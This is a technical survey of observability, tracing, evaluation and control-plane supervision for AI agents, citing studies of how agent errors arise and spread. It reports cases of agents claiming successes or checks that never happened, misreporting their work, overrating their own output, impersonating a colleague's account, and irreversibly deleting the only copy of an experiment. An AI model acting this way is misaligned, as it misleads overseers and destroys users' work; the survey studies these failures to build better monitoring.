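# Evaluation and Observability Infrastructure for AI Agents, and the Control Planes That Supervise Them

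## What an agent run is, and the tools that record, test and supervise it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It reads a task, takes an action such as searching a database or running code, reads the result, and repeats until it stops with an answer. People use agents to write software, answer customers and, increasingly, do research. An agent can search the literature, write and run an analysis, and draft the conclusion without anyone checking the steps in between. An early mistake can therefore reach the conclusion without making it read any worse. Engineers have built systems to guard against this. Some record what the agent did, some test how well it works, some check actions before they take effect, and some review the finished result. Much of this technology and its vocabulary comes from running web services and computer networks, and the vocabulary doesn't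 always fit agents well.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains each step of the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model receives: standing instructions, definitions of the tools it may call, notes on permissions and the working folder, and then the user's request. The model produces either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The model can't run the command itself, so the surrounding program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call.

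A step is one pass through the agent's loop, consisting of a model output and any tool call with its result. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first step to the last. Other writers use different units. In Codex, a "turn" covers everything between the user's message and the final reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls.

The harness is the program around the model. It supplies the tools, keeps the text the model reads and executes the model's actions. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, gives the usual formula, agent = model + harness, and credits its popularity to a series of posts for the software company LangChain early that year. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. The same model may therefore score differently in another harness.

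Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes four conditions for a harness: a loop, an interface to tools, active management of what the model reads, and at least one control mechanism that does not depend on the model obeying instructions. The last condition is partly a judgment about how a harness should be built, since a loop with tools can run without any checks. Macedo includes it because an agent that hits an obstacle will sometimes report a success that never happened, and telling it not to is a weak remedy. The paper also distinguishes the agent harness, which acts during the task, from the evaluation harness, which runs an agent through a set of tests and collects the scores.

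A model's context is everything it reads at a given moment, and the limit on its size is called the context window. Codex resends the whole conversation with every model call, so a long run approaches that limit. When the conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter set of items, a step called compaction. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks whether compaction is needed after every tool result. Compaction lets the agent continue, but a detail the model read at step 9 may no longer be in its context at step 30. In Codex, part of the compacted material is also encrypted, so a person cannot simply read it to see what was kept. The context is therefore a poor record of a run, and a good record has to be stored elsewhere.

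### Logging, monitoring, evaluation and control

Logging means storing that record. For an agent, the central record is the trace, which links the model calls, tool calls and messages of a run in order. Monitoring means watching for known problems, such as a rising error rate, excessive spending or an agent that repeats the same action. Evaluation means measuring performance against a standard of success. Control means allowing or stopping actions.

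People confuse the four partly because they all use the same data, called telemetry. OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common formats for this data. Its *AI Agent Observability* explains that telemetry is traditionally used for monitoring and troubleshooting, and that with agents it also goes into evaluation tools. Products also combine the activities, often under the name observability, which properly means how well someone can work out what happened inside a system from the records it leaves.

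These tools differ in how they can affect a run. A log only records it, while a monitor can raise an alarm that a person or program must then act on. An evaluation usually produces a figure for many runs and may not affect the one in progress. Control is the only one of the four that can stop an action before it happens.

A small experiment in *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the difference matters. The researchers built 32 tasks that resembled familiar online services, ran each three times, and corrupted one decision in 72 of the 96 runs. In a refund task, for instance, the agent might update the wrong customer's order. To pass, a run had to end in the correct state without any unsafe operations along the way. With no intervention, 25% of runs passed. When repair began only after a run had failed a final check, 99% of runs ended in the correct state,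 but the share free of unsafe operations stayed at 50%, because a run that had tampered with an order still counted as unsafe after the order was corrected. When a detector could interrupt the agent partway, the share free of unsafe operations rose to 87.5% and the overall pass rate to 85.4%.

The detector caught every planted fault and raised no false alarms, but this reflects the choice of faults more than the ability of detectors in general. The finding about timing is more reliable. Runs still failed when the harmful action became irreversible before the next check, and only a check before the action could have helped in those cases. Wang and colleagues call monitoring a "passive prerequisite", but every version of their system included it, so the experiment can't be used to estimate what monitoring contributes by itself.

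An evaluation needs a way to grade an agent's run. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Code can check that quickly, cheaply and consistently, but it is much less useful for judging whether a literature review is complete or whether an argument follows from its evidence. People can judge such things, but they are slow and expensive.

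A judge model is a language model that grades or labels another model's work. It may score an answer against written criteria, choose the better of two answers, or check whether the sources an agent retrieved support its claims. It can handle free-form text and tasks with many acceptable answers. However, it can give different verdicts on the same work, and it costs more than checking with code. For research tasks, Anthropic advises frequently comparing the judge's verdicts with those of human experts. Letting the agent grade its own work is worse. In a post on harness design for long-running applications, Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work even when a human would find it plainly mediocre. A separate judge removes that bias, but it can still assess only what its operators give it.

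### Control plane and data plane

The terms "control plane" and "data plane" come from computer networks. *The Road to SDN*, a history of programmable networks by Feamster, Rexford and Zegura, defines the control plane as the part that decides how to handle traffic and the data plane as the part that forwards traffic according to those decisions. Early telephone networks clearly separated the two, but conventional internet routers combined them tightly in one device, and network operators found it very hard to debug a configuration or predict which way traffic would go. Between about 2001 and 2007, researchers worked on separating them. OpenFlow, the interface that first spread the idea widely, lets one control program direct many switches by installing rules in them. Each rule picks out some of the traffic and forwards it, drops it or sends it everywhere.

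*Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015), a reference document on networking terminology, assigns monitoring and configuration to a management plane and forwarding decisions to a control plane. People mostly dropped this distinction when they began using the term "control plane" for AI agents.

The rest of the scheme carried over fairly directly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a definition from a 2008 networking paper, in which the control plane decides what the data plane may do. In *Brain API* (2026), a design for agent systems that operate under policies, the control plane interprets a request, applies the policies and produces a plan, while the data plane executes the plan and reports back. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds a reason specific to language models. It argues that because a model's output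 is probabilistic, deterministic code outside the model should approve permissions, keep the audit log and handle recovery from failures. Its examples are the approval policies in Codex and the hooks in Anthropic's Claude Code, which run a user's own commands at set points in the agent's work.

One important difference from networks is that an agent's model chooses its own next action, whereas a switch only applies rules. Much of the decision-making therefore stays in the data plane, and the control plane decides only which of the chosen actions may go ahead. That is harder than matching a packet on a few header fields, because whether an analysis step is sound depends on what the data mean.

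Drawing two components as separate boxes in a diagram does not make them separate in practice. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) makes this point about caches, quota checks and automatic retries, any of which can bypass the agreed rules. In Bolin's simpler example, the sandbox that Codex describes to its model limits file and network access only for the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

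Vendors also use "control plane" as a marketing term, and its meaning varies. Microsoft (2025) introduced Agent 365 in November of that year as "the control plane for AI agents", and the product page, *Stay in control as agents become part of everyday work*, lists a registry of agents, usage figures, access control and threat protection. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* gives a broader definition that includes deployment, request routing, shared memory and version management. The analyst firm Forrester considers independence essential, and its *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* calls for oversight that works across vendors and sits outside the agent's execution loop. Microsoft's governance features do not quite meet that standard, since according to Current Analysis' *Lack of AI Agent Oversight Brings Dueling Approaches* (2026) they are spread through its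 own platforms instead of forming a separate layer above all vendors' agents. Fiddler AI, itself a vendor, complains in *The Control Plane for AI Agents* that vendors attach the phrase to whatever they already sold, and the complaint looks fair.

Research papers also differ in how they use "control plane" and "data plane". *Software-Defined Agentic Serving* (Agarwal, Laju and colleagues, 2026) borrows the split between the two from networking to make groups of agents run faster. Its controller chooses, for example, whether one agent sends its output to another in batches or as a stream, and the prototype raised throughput by up to 3.6 times. The design does not address whether the output is correct. In *Governing Cloud Data Pipelines with Agentic AI* (2025), the agents make up the control plane and propose changes to the data pipelines beneath them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for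 Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses "data plane" for the part that enforces rules about which data an action may touch, which most of the other designs would place in the control plane.

Here, the control plane is the part of a system, separate from the agent, that decides what the agent may do, and the data plane is the agent and its tools. A registry or dashboard belongs to the control plane only if it can lead to an agent's action being refused.

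### When every tool call succeeds and the answer is wrong

Operators of ordinary software monitor error messages, status codes and response times, which works fairly well when faults cause crashes, refusals or delays. An agent can fail without causing any of these. Wang and colleagues describe a scheduling agent whose user wants to keep an old appointment until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old appointment first, then finds no free slot. Every tool call returns a success code, but the calls are in the wrong order. In their other case, an expenses agent classes a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, and the trace shows a normal path from receipt to payment. Both cases are illustrations and don't establish how often such failures happen, but they show why conventional alarms would miss them.

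The same problem can occur in research, where its consequences are less visible. Suppose a hospital group asks an agent to compare two existing predictors of drug response, one established and one new, on the same 1,000 patients. One table holds the patients' laboratory measurements and another records how they responded to treatment. At step 9 of a 40-step run, the agent joins the two tables by patient number. One hospital's patient numbers begin with a zero that is missing from one of the tables, so 120 patients, 12% of the total, have no match and the join drops them without warning. The remaining steps clean the data, apply both predictors and draw the charts. At step 40, the agent writes that the new predictor is 4 percentage points more accurate.

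No tool call failed. The join ran at normal speed and returned a tidy table of 880 patients, and every later step relied on it. Nothing in the software's behaviour shows that 880 is wrong. To detect the error, a checker has to know enough about the study to recognise that the join should have kept every patient.

The 4-point lead may be correct for the 880 patients, where it amounts to about 35 extra patients predicted correctly. If the two predictors do equally well on the missing 120, the lead over all 1,000 shrinks only to 3.5 points, but if the new predictor is about 29 points worse on them, the lead disappears. The missing patients all come from one hospital, which may treat older or sicker people, so there is no good reason to assume that they resemble the rest. The agent claims a result for 1,000 patients on evidence from 880, and a judge model that reads only the final text cannot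 detect this.

The machinery against such errors acts at different points of the run:

| Point in the run | Mechanism | What it could do here |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Tests on tasks with known answers, repeated many times | Measure how often this agent loses rows when it joins tables |
| Steps 1 to 40 | Trace | Keep the code of the join and the size of each table before and after |
| End of step 8 | Checkpoint, a saved state of the run | Let someone resume from the two intact tables |
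| Step 9, before the join runs | Gate on actions, a check that an action must pass | Require the join to halt if any patient has no match; a check of permissions alone would let it through, since the agent may read both tables |
| Steps 9 to 39 | Live monitor, with a person to answer its alarms | Raise an alarm when 1,000 patients become 880 |
| Step 40 | Gate on claims | Hold back "4 points better" until the agent accounts for all 1,000 patients |
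| After step 40 | Provenance, the recorded chain from a result to its origins | Lead a reader from the 4 points back to the 880-row table and the join |
| After step 40 | Search for the step that caused the failure | Identify step 9, though the false claim appears only at step 40 |
| After step 40 | Audit agent, which took no part in the research | Check the claim against the trace and recompute the comparison with the missing patients restored |

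## How errors enter a run and reach the result

In the hospital example, one faulty join at step 9 spoiled a conclusion at step 40. The simplest way to estimate how often an agent avoids such mistakes is to assume that each step is right with probability p, whatever happened before it. A run of n steps is then free of error with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes 40 steps without an error about 67% of the time, and 100 steps only about 37% of the time.

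If a check immediately corrects 80% of errors, the share of steps that leave an error behind falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps with no uncorrected errors rises to about 82% (0.998^100). The run length at which the agent has an even chance of finishing without uncorrected errors rises from 69 steps to 346. Without any check, the agent would have to make fewer than one error in about 950 steps to have a 90% chance of finishing 100 steps without an error.

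This explains why an agent that is good at single steps may still be poor at long tasks. But in the runs that researchers have examined, one mistake made another more likely and not every mistake ruined the result, contrary to the model's assumptions.

### Where the simple model breaks down

The most detailed evidence comes from Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They assembled 2,518 runs: 1,851 on tasks in a computer terminal, 565 on repairs to real software and 102 on analyses of biological data. Most of the agents used models from 2025. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. For the terminal and software runs, every step is also labeled correct or incorrect. A step counts as incorrect only if the agent made a decision that changed something, was wrong given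 the evidence available to the agent at the time, and led away from a solution.

These labels show that errors cluster within runs. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software repair and 5.3% in terminal tasks. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. In the terminal runs, about 10.9% of steps were wrong, and the average run had 31 steps. If errors occurred independently at that rate, about 3% of runs of that length would have no wrong steps, but 55% of the terminal runs had none. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular run.

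Rahman and colleagues take the clustering to mean that errors spread from step to step. But some of it probably occurs because a weak model on a hard task errs often throughout a run. When researchers pool many runs, one wrong step therefore predicts another even where it didn't cause it.

Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. In 343 runs the agent solved the task despite a marked mistake. In another 588 it failed, although the annotators could not identify any single step where it went wrong. A single action can also do more damage than the whole task was worth. An agent that ran out of disk space while building a project cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute, and the run still passed its test. Judge models found an irreversible, destructive action in between 3 and 14 of the runs that passed, depending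 on the model.

The p^n model also predicts the wrong shape of decline, since it implies that each added step reduces success by the same proportion. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this by lengthening tasks in a controlled way, either inserting steps that no agent could skip or chaining several tasks together. It covered more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success tended to hold up or fall slowly at first and then drop abruptly. The drop came almost immediately on websites and later for operating systems and databases. Because one extension could add several steps, the curves don't give a precise error rate per step, but they don't look much like what a constant rate would produce.

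One likely reason is that long runs can fail in ways that short runs rarely do. A user tells an agent never to touch the tables that hold payments, and much later, during a clean-up, the agent proposes deleting an index on one of those tables. The instruction is still in its context but no longer affects what it does. In a database example from the same study, an agent builds an intermediate table and forgets to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis uses that table and reports inflated figures. Each later query may be sound in itself, as the later steps were in the hospital run, so the model would count one error among many correct steps even though all the results are wrong.

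The number of steps in a run can also vary. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions it requires, regardless of which agent attempts it. An agent may take far more steps than that. If it spends 50 actions failing at a simple task, the run is long because of the errors, rather than the errors happening because the run is long.

### What follows the first mistake

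Rahman and colleagues defined 88 categories of mistake in ten families before they began classifying, and 78 of them occurred. A judge model then used each run and its human labels to classify 6,967 mistakes. It assigned each mistake a family and a category, and recorded which third of the run it fell in. It also labeled each one as either a root fault, meaning a new mistake, or a cascade fault, meaning one that followed from an earlier mistake.

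The most common mistakes were mostly consequences of other mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, made up 45.1% of all mistakes, but the judge classed only 35% of them as root faults. Reasoning errors made up just 10.8%, but 69% of those were root faults. Reasoning and planning errors together accounted for 46% of the first mistakes in runs, and faulty actions for 24%. An operator who fixes the most frequent kind of error in a log will therefore spend much of the effort on errors that other errors caused.

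Root faults, meaning mistakes not caused by earlier ones, made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run, 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last. A checker who looks only at the end of a run will therefore mostly find errors that stem from earlier ones. The total number of mistakes rose over the same thirds, so the falling share doesn't mean that agents make fewer fresh mistakes as they go on.

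Agents usually don't recover from their mistakes on their own. In 69.5% of the runs with an identifiable first mistake, the agent never solved the task, and in 38.5% it never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. When the environment gave no visible sign of trouble, agents noticed the mistake in only about one case in seven. Surprisingly, within both software repair and terminal work, agents that noticed their mistake solved the task about as often as those that didn't, with success rates no more than two percentage points apart.

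Feedback seems to matter more than whether the agent notices its mistake. In software repair, the agents' reasoning missed the mistake 76% of the time, yet they solved 72% of these tasks because a failing test exposed the fault and a passing test confirmed the repair. In terminal tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the environment. This is plausible, but the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, and nobody varied the feedback on the same task. If they are right, research tasks are at a disadvantage, because an analysis of patient data has no test that fails when the conclusion is false. Agents in the study's science runs did badly at both noticing mistakes and recovering from them, but there were too few runs to support a firm conclusion.

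The study also reports that roughly 84% of failed terminal and software runs were "silent", meaning that the last step looked correct. (The paper, which still contains unfilled placeholders, gives 84.1% in one place and 83.5% in another.) This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a failed run in which no step was marked as wrong counts as silent by definition, and such runs made up 43% of all failures. A last step can also look correct without giving a convincing answer. Still, the figure shows that checking only the last step would miss most failures.

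### Choosing among several runs

Rahman and colleagues also tried to make agents more reliable by training Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to read a run and label every step as correct or incorrect. Scout first learned from worked examples that matched the human labels, and then from rewards for its own attempts.

Most steps in a run are correct, so a model can score well by approving everything. To prevent this, the reward for step labels multiplied the share of correct steps approved by the share of wrong steps caught. A model that approved every step of a failed run therefore received nothing for its step labels, whereas averaging the two rates would have given it half credit. A smaller part of the reward, 30%, was for a correct verdict on the whole run.

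At test time, the agent attempted each task several times, Scout estimated how likely each attempt was to be correct but did not repair any, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five attempts each, success rose from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, it rose from 75.6% to 78.0%, only 1.2 points above the best single agent in the comparison. On BixBench, a set of biological data analyses, it rose from 50.1% to 53.2% with 16 attempts per task. Scout had seen no science runs in training, so some of its skill carried over, though 3 points is a small gain for 16 attempts.

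Selection can help only when at least one attempt is right. If the same agent repeated the hospital comparison 16 times, it might well drop the same 120 patients every time. Selection also cannot undo harm an attempt has already done. The researchers suggest using such a model to interrupt a run as soon as a mistake occurs, but they did not test that.

### From the first wrong belief to the visible symptom

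A label such as "faulty action" doesn't tell an engineer where a check should have been. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, set out to record the whole path of an error. For each failed run their "episode record" notes:

- the origin: the step at which the error entered, what the agent was doing, and which part of the system's state it corrupted
- the propagation: the later steps that reused the corrupted state
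- the detection and response: who flagged a problem, if anyone, and whether the response removed it
- the consequence: the failure that finally became visible

In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated software company has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code is kept. It changes the name on the account it is using to "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex in the company chat. It then sends the question to someone else and reports for 81 turns that it is waiting for a reply. The origin is the decision to rename the account, the propagation is the belief that Alex has received the question, and the consequence is the 81 turns of waiting. The error went undetected, although two of the agent's observations showed what had gone wrong.

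The researchers applied the record to 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, 88 of them from Who&When, a public collection in which people have marked the decisive step of each run. Most errors entered while the agents were carrying out an action (34 runs) or deciding what to do (24). In 71 runs, the first thing to be wrong was the agents' own picture of the task, such as a plan, a list of facts or a belief about what a web page had shown. Of the errors, 42% began as wrong decisions made with adequate information. Another 26% began as fabrications, in which an agent stated a fact it had not established or claimed a check it had not made.

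In the Who&When runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom appeared after another 67% of the run. In a 40-step run, that would put the error at about step 7 and the symptom 27 steps later. The actual median distance was 5.5 steps because many of these runs were short.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 3,843 coding runs by seven models on Terminal-Bench and annotated 1,794 of them by hand, more than 63,000 steps in all. Failures typically began within the first few steps, came mostly from "epistemic" errors, which concern what the agent knows or believes, and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite this study to support the claim that failures start early. They accurately report the early start and the late symptoms but omit the point about recovery, which matters more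 to anyone deciding when to check a run.

However, errors do not always start early. In the failed terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues selected for their benchmark, the median first mistake came at step 7, and the median run had 24 steps. In the failed software runs, it came at step 14 of 23. Different definitions explain part of the gap between these results and the episode record. Rahman's annotators marked a mistake only when the agent made a decision that changed something, whereas the episode record starts when the wrong belief enters the plan. The episode record also placed the origin earlier than the decisive step marked in Who&When in 37 of the 88 runs, and later in 11.

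In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure became visible. The table of 880 rows in the hospital example is this kind of evidence. In 41 of those runs, an agent had the evidence in front of it and never mentioned it. In 19 more, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on, as when a verifier remarked that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Someone or something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the error. A typical response changed the next action but left the belief behind it unchanged.

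These figures come only from failed runs. Runs in which an agent read the evidence and corrected itself would mostly have succeeded, so the complete absence of successful repairs in the sample is partly a result of how the researchers chose the runs. A reader who has the whole run and knows it failed will also spot a contradiction more easily than an agent in the middle of it.

For each failure the researchers then asked which controls could have both seen the error and reached the thing that was wrong. The main ones were:

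| Control | Could have reached the error (of 95 runs) | Most direct control (runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence the agents left unused | 70 | 11 |
| Task contract, which fixes the goal and limits at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 | 17 |
| Rules for stalled runs and for when to stop | 38 | 14 |
| Provenance, which requires a source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
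| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Policy rules applied during the run | 30 | 3 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |
| Checkpoint | 1 | 0 |

The checkpoint row contains only one run, although Wang, Wen and colleagues also judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. The count is low because a checkpoint cannot detect errors, so it helps only after another control has found one. In 56 runs, even a restored agent would have repeated the mistake, because the fault lay in its plan, instructions or stopping rule.

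The whole table consists of judgments about what would have happened with the controls in place, because nobody reran the agents with them. A control that had access to the evidence might still have failed to use it, as the verifier of the gyms did.

One source of error was outside the agents. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs of a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of those 25, Who&When's annotators blamed a different agent, usually the one that browses the web. A simple text search found these cases, so identifying them required no interpretation.

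### Errors particular to research

An agent can carry out every step of a study competently and still have designed the wrong study. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined this by asking agents to rediscover published findings. Each agent received a research question and data from a machine-learning paper, but not the paper's method or conclusions, and had to design an experiment, run it and report what it found. The evaluation then split the agent's report into separate claims and compared them with the published ones. On the 30 main tasks, the best agent scored 46.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of its claims were right with how many of the published findings it recovered. The runs date mostly from August 2025, so the score is weak evidence about current agents, though the kinds of error are likely to change more slowly.

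The first kind of error is a changed method. In one of the source papers, human researchers tested whether GPT-3.5 makes different medical predictions for patients of different races. They removed every hint of race from the patients' notes, then added a single racial label and compared the predictions. *FIRE-Bench* reports that the agents skipped the removal step and added labels to notes that still contained other hints of race. Two of the four agents scored zero in all three attempts. This mistake would not cause a software error, because the code runs with or without a proper baseline.

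But in one agent's summary of the same task, printed in the paper's appendix, the agent states that it did remove the hints. Either that agent misreported its work or not every run skipped the stage. The agent also disclosed as a limitation that it could read only 182 of the model's 500 answers, but it still concluded that race made no difference.

A changed goal is a more basic fault, in which the agent plans to answer a different question from the one it was given. An unsound implementation is a bug that corrupts the results. For example, an agent might fail to extract a model's final answers and so record an accuracy of zero on every dataset. The join in the hospital example is also this kind of bug.

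The fourth kind, which *FIRE-Bench* calls "laziness", is running an experiment on too few samples. The name is not always fair, because a limit on calls can keep the sample small. One agent tested whether models improve when they review their own answers, using 30 questions from each of three datasets. Three rounds of answers took 270 calls to each model, and the agent's instructions allowed only 300. But 30 questions are too few to show much. On one dataset, GPT-3.5's accuracy went from 20% to 23% and back to 20%, a difference of one question, and the agent reported this as a small, inconsistent improvement.

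The last kind of error is a wrong conclusion from sound data. In one task, the published finding was that models use information best when it comes at the start or end of a long text, and worst when it comes in the middle. An agent reported only that accuracy declined after the start, and this was labeled as a failure to notice a slight recovery at the end. That label is also debatable. Another summary in the paper, on the same question, gives accuracies of 53.4% for early positions, 42.7% for the middle and 45.1% for late ones, and the agent's own test showed that the rise from middle to late could easily be chance. With numbers like those, it would be reasonable to report no recovery.

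Most of the errors came from planning and drawing conclusions, and fewer came from coding. This pattern may be limited to experiments that need little computing. On a further set of tasks that analysed neural networks and needed more computing, the main problems were in writing and running the code. Some of the counted errors may also not be mistakes, since a "changed method" means a departure from what the original researchers did, and a different method can be valid. *FIRE-Bench* found few signs of this. Depending on the agent, 4.5% to 10.9% of the unmatched claims were plausible alternatives, while 42% to 71% contradicted the published result.

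### How far to trust the labels

Most of these findings depend on a judgment about what went wrong, often made by a language model. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two labellers, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The human annotators in the study by Rahman and colleagues reached 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. The figures on how errors cluster are the most reliable of these findings because they use only human labels. For the science runs, the annotators could see a model's suggestions while they worked, so those labels are less independent.

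The split between root and cascade faults is less reliable. Two judge models agreed on it with a kappa of 0.64, and on the family of the mistake with a kappa of 0.66. Both were Gemini models, so they may share blind spots, and their agreement shows consistency more than accuracy. Their kappa was only 0.81 for which third of a run a mistake fell in, even though counting can determine that. Random errors like these would tend to hide the fall from 58% to 39%, while a bias toward labeling late mistakes as consequences of earlier ones would exaggerate it. For the exact category, the kappa was 0.30, so a ranking of the 78 types would mean very little, and the researchers sensibly avoid relying on one.

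The judge in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* agreed with a human annotator at 0.84, while two humans agreed with each other at only 0.61. The judge was compared with one annotator on 40 runs, so the higher figure isn't evidence that it labels better than a person. It may show only that the judge labels much as that annotator does.

*FIRE-Bench* had a model propose each error type and researchers review it, which catches obvious mistakes but can lead reviewers to accept a wrong label because it sounds plausible. Its published accuracy check (precision 0.95, recall 0.86) measured only how well the software split reports into claims. That check was also lenient, since in one worked example the annotator matched "the last position shows a mild rebound" with a different claim, a recommendation to put key content at the beginning.

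The episode records need the most caution, because a language model (Claude) wrote all of them and nobody has measured its agreement with human annotators. Claude had to find each error as well as describe it, and finding errors is harder. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to locate the first mistake in software and terminal runs, no model matched the human label in more than a third of the runs. The records do place the decisive error within one step of where humans marked it in 59% of the Who&When runs, but in only 45% of the long ones. The general pattern of early errors and unused evidence is therefore more believable than the exact percentages. The ranking of controls is weaker still. It puts an independent language-model judge first, but that is only a language model's opinion of which control could have reached the most errors.

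## Recording what an agent did

The 880-row table in the hospital example could have exposed the faulty join, but only if the trace had recorded the table's size. A trace consists of spans. Each span records one timed operation, such as a model call or a database query, and links it to the operation that started it.

### How a trace is made

Programmers developed tracing for services in which one request passes through many programs. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, apply it to groups of agents, and the same mechanism works for a single agent. For the join at step 9, it would go roughly as follows:

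1. The model has asked for some Python code to run. Before running it, the harness opens a span, gives it a new identifier and notes the time.
2. The span also receives a trace identifier, which is the same for every span in the run, and the identifier of its parent. Here the parent is the span for the run as a whole, which is already open.
3. The harness attaches attributes, which are named values such as the name of the tool.
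4. The code runs. If it queries a database, the query gets its own span, with the tool call as its parent.
5. When the code returns, the harness adds what it couldn't know earlier, such as the type of any error, and closes the span. The closing time fixes the duration.
6. An exporter sends the closed span to storage, usually in a batch with others. A viewer later uses the identifiers to rebuild the tree.

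The identifiers have to be passed along with the work, a process engineers call context propagation. Within one program, the tracing library tracks which span is open. Between programs, the sender has to put the identifiers into the message and the receiver has to read them. If either step fails, the second program starts a new trace, and its work looks unrelated to the run.

Exporters normally send a span only after it closes, so the span for the whole run arrives last, perhaps hours after the spans beneath it. If the harness crashes, that span may never arrive. Programs that raise alarms from live traces have to work with an incomplete tree.

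### What the trace shows about step 9

Part of the tree for the hospital run might look like this, with invented identifiers and times:

```
invoke_agent drug-response   id 01  parent --   38 min  no error
├─ chat example-model        id 16  parent 01   7.1 s   no error   step 8
├─ execute_tool run_python   id 17  parent 01   2.4 s   no error   step 8
├─ chat example-model        id 18  parent 01   6.3 s   no error   step 9
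├─ execute_tool run_python   id 19  parent 01   0.9 s   no error   step 9
│  ├─ SELECT lab_results     id 20  parent 19   0.2 s   1,000 rows
│  └─ SELECT responses       id 21  parent 19   0.2 s   1,000 rows
├─ chat example-model        id 22  parent 01   5.8 s   no error   step 10
└─ execute_tool run_python   id 23  parent 01   1.7 s   no error   step 10
```

A reader can see the order of events, how long each one took, and that none of them raised an error. The two queries returned 1,000 rows each. But the join has no span, because it ran in the Python program's memory and nobody had set up the tracing library to record it, so the number 880 is missing. Even the two query spans exist only if someone has instrumented (added tracing to) the program that runs the code.

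The number might still be recorded elsewhere. If the code printed the size of the joined table, the harness passed that output to the model at step 10, so a trace that stores the full text of model calls would include it. If no step printed it, even storing every message wouldn't capture it.

An engineer could instead have the code record the row counts of both tables and of the joined result as attributes on the span at step 9. A simple program could then detect that 1,000 rows had become 880. However, someone would have had to decide before the run to record row counts.

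### The OpenTelemetry conventions

A viewer can read traces from many harnesses only if the traces use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry publishes lists of such names, called semantic conventions. The two main ones for AI agents are *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The spans in the tree above follow their naming scheme.

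| Operation | Span name | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent invocation | `invoke_agent` and the agent's name | The agent's name, identifier and version; the conversation it belongs to |
| Model call | The type of call, such as `chat`, and the model's name | The model requested and the model that answered; settings such as temperature; why the model stopped; tokens read and written |
| Tool call | `execute_tool` and the tool's name | The tool's name and details of the call |

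The conventions record the requested model separately from the model that responded, because a request for "gpt-4", for example, may go to a particular dated version. Someone who wants to repeat a run needs to know which version responded.

Each attribute also has a requirement level. For a model call, only the type of operation and the provider are always required. An error type is required only if the call failed, and token counts are recommended. A span can therefore comply with the conventions but contain almost nothing that would help someone investigate a wrong result. Even the provider's name may be wrong, since many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models.

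Recording the text itself is an opt-in setting, which covers the model's input and output messages, the standing instructions and the tool definitions. A tool's output reaches the model as an input message in the next call, so with the setting off, the record of step 10 in the hospital run's trace would omit any printed "880".

Another gap appears when one agent calls another on a remote server. The caller's span records when it sent the request and when the answer came back. The remote agent's steps in between appear only if that agent also produces spans and continues the same trace.

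Sources disagree about how settled the conventions are. OpenTelemetry gave both documents the status "Development", and Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that the conventions still had it in May 2026. OpenTelemetry later moved them to a separate repository. Its notice on the old page, *Moved*, gives neither a date nor a status. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) dates the move to June and reports that the new repository still marked the conventions "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August.

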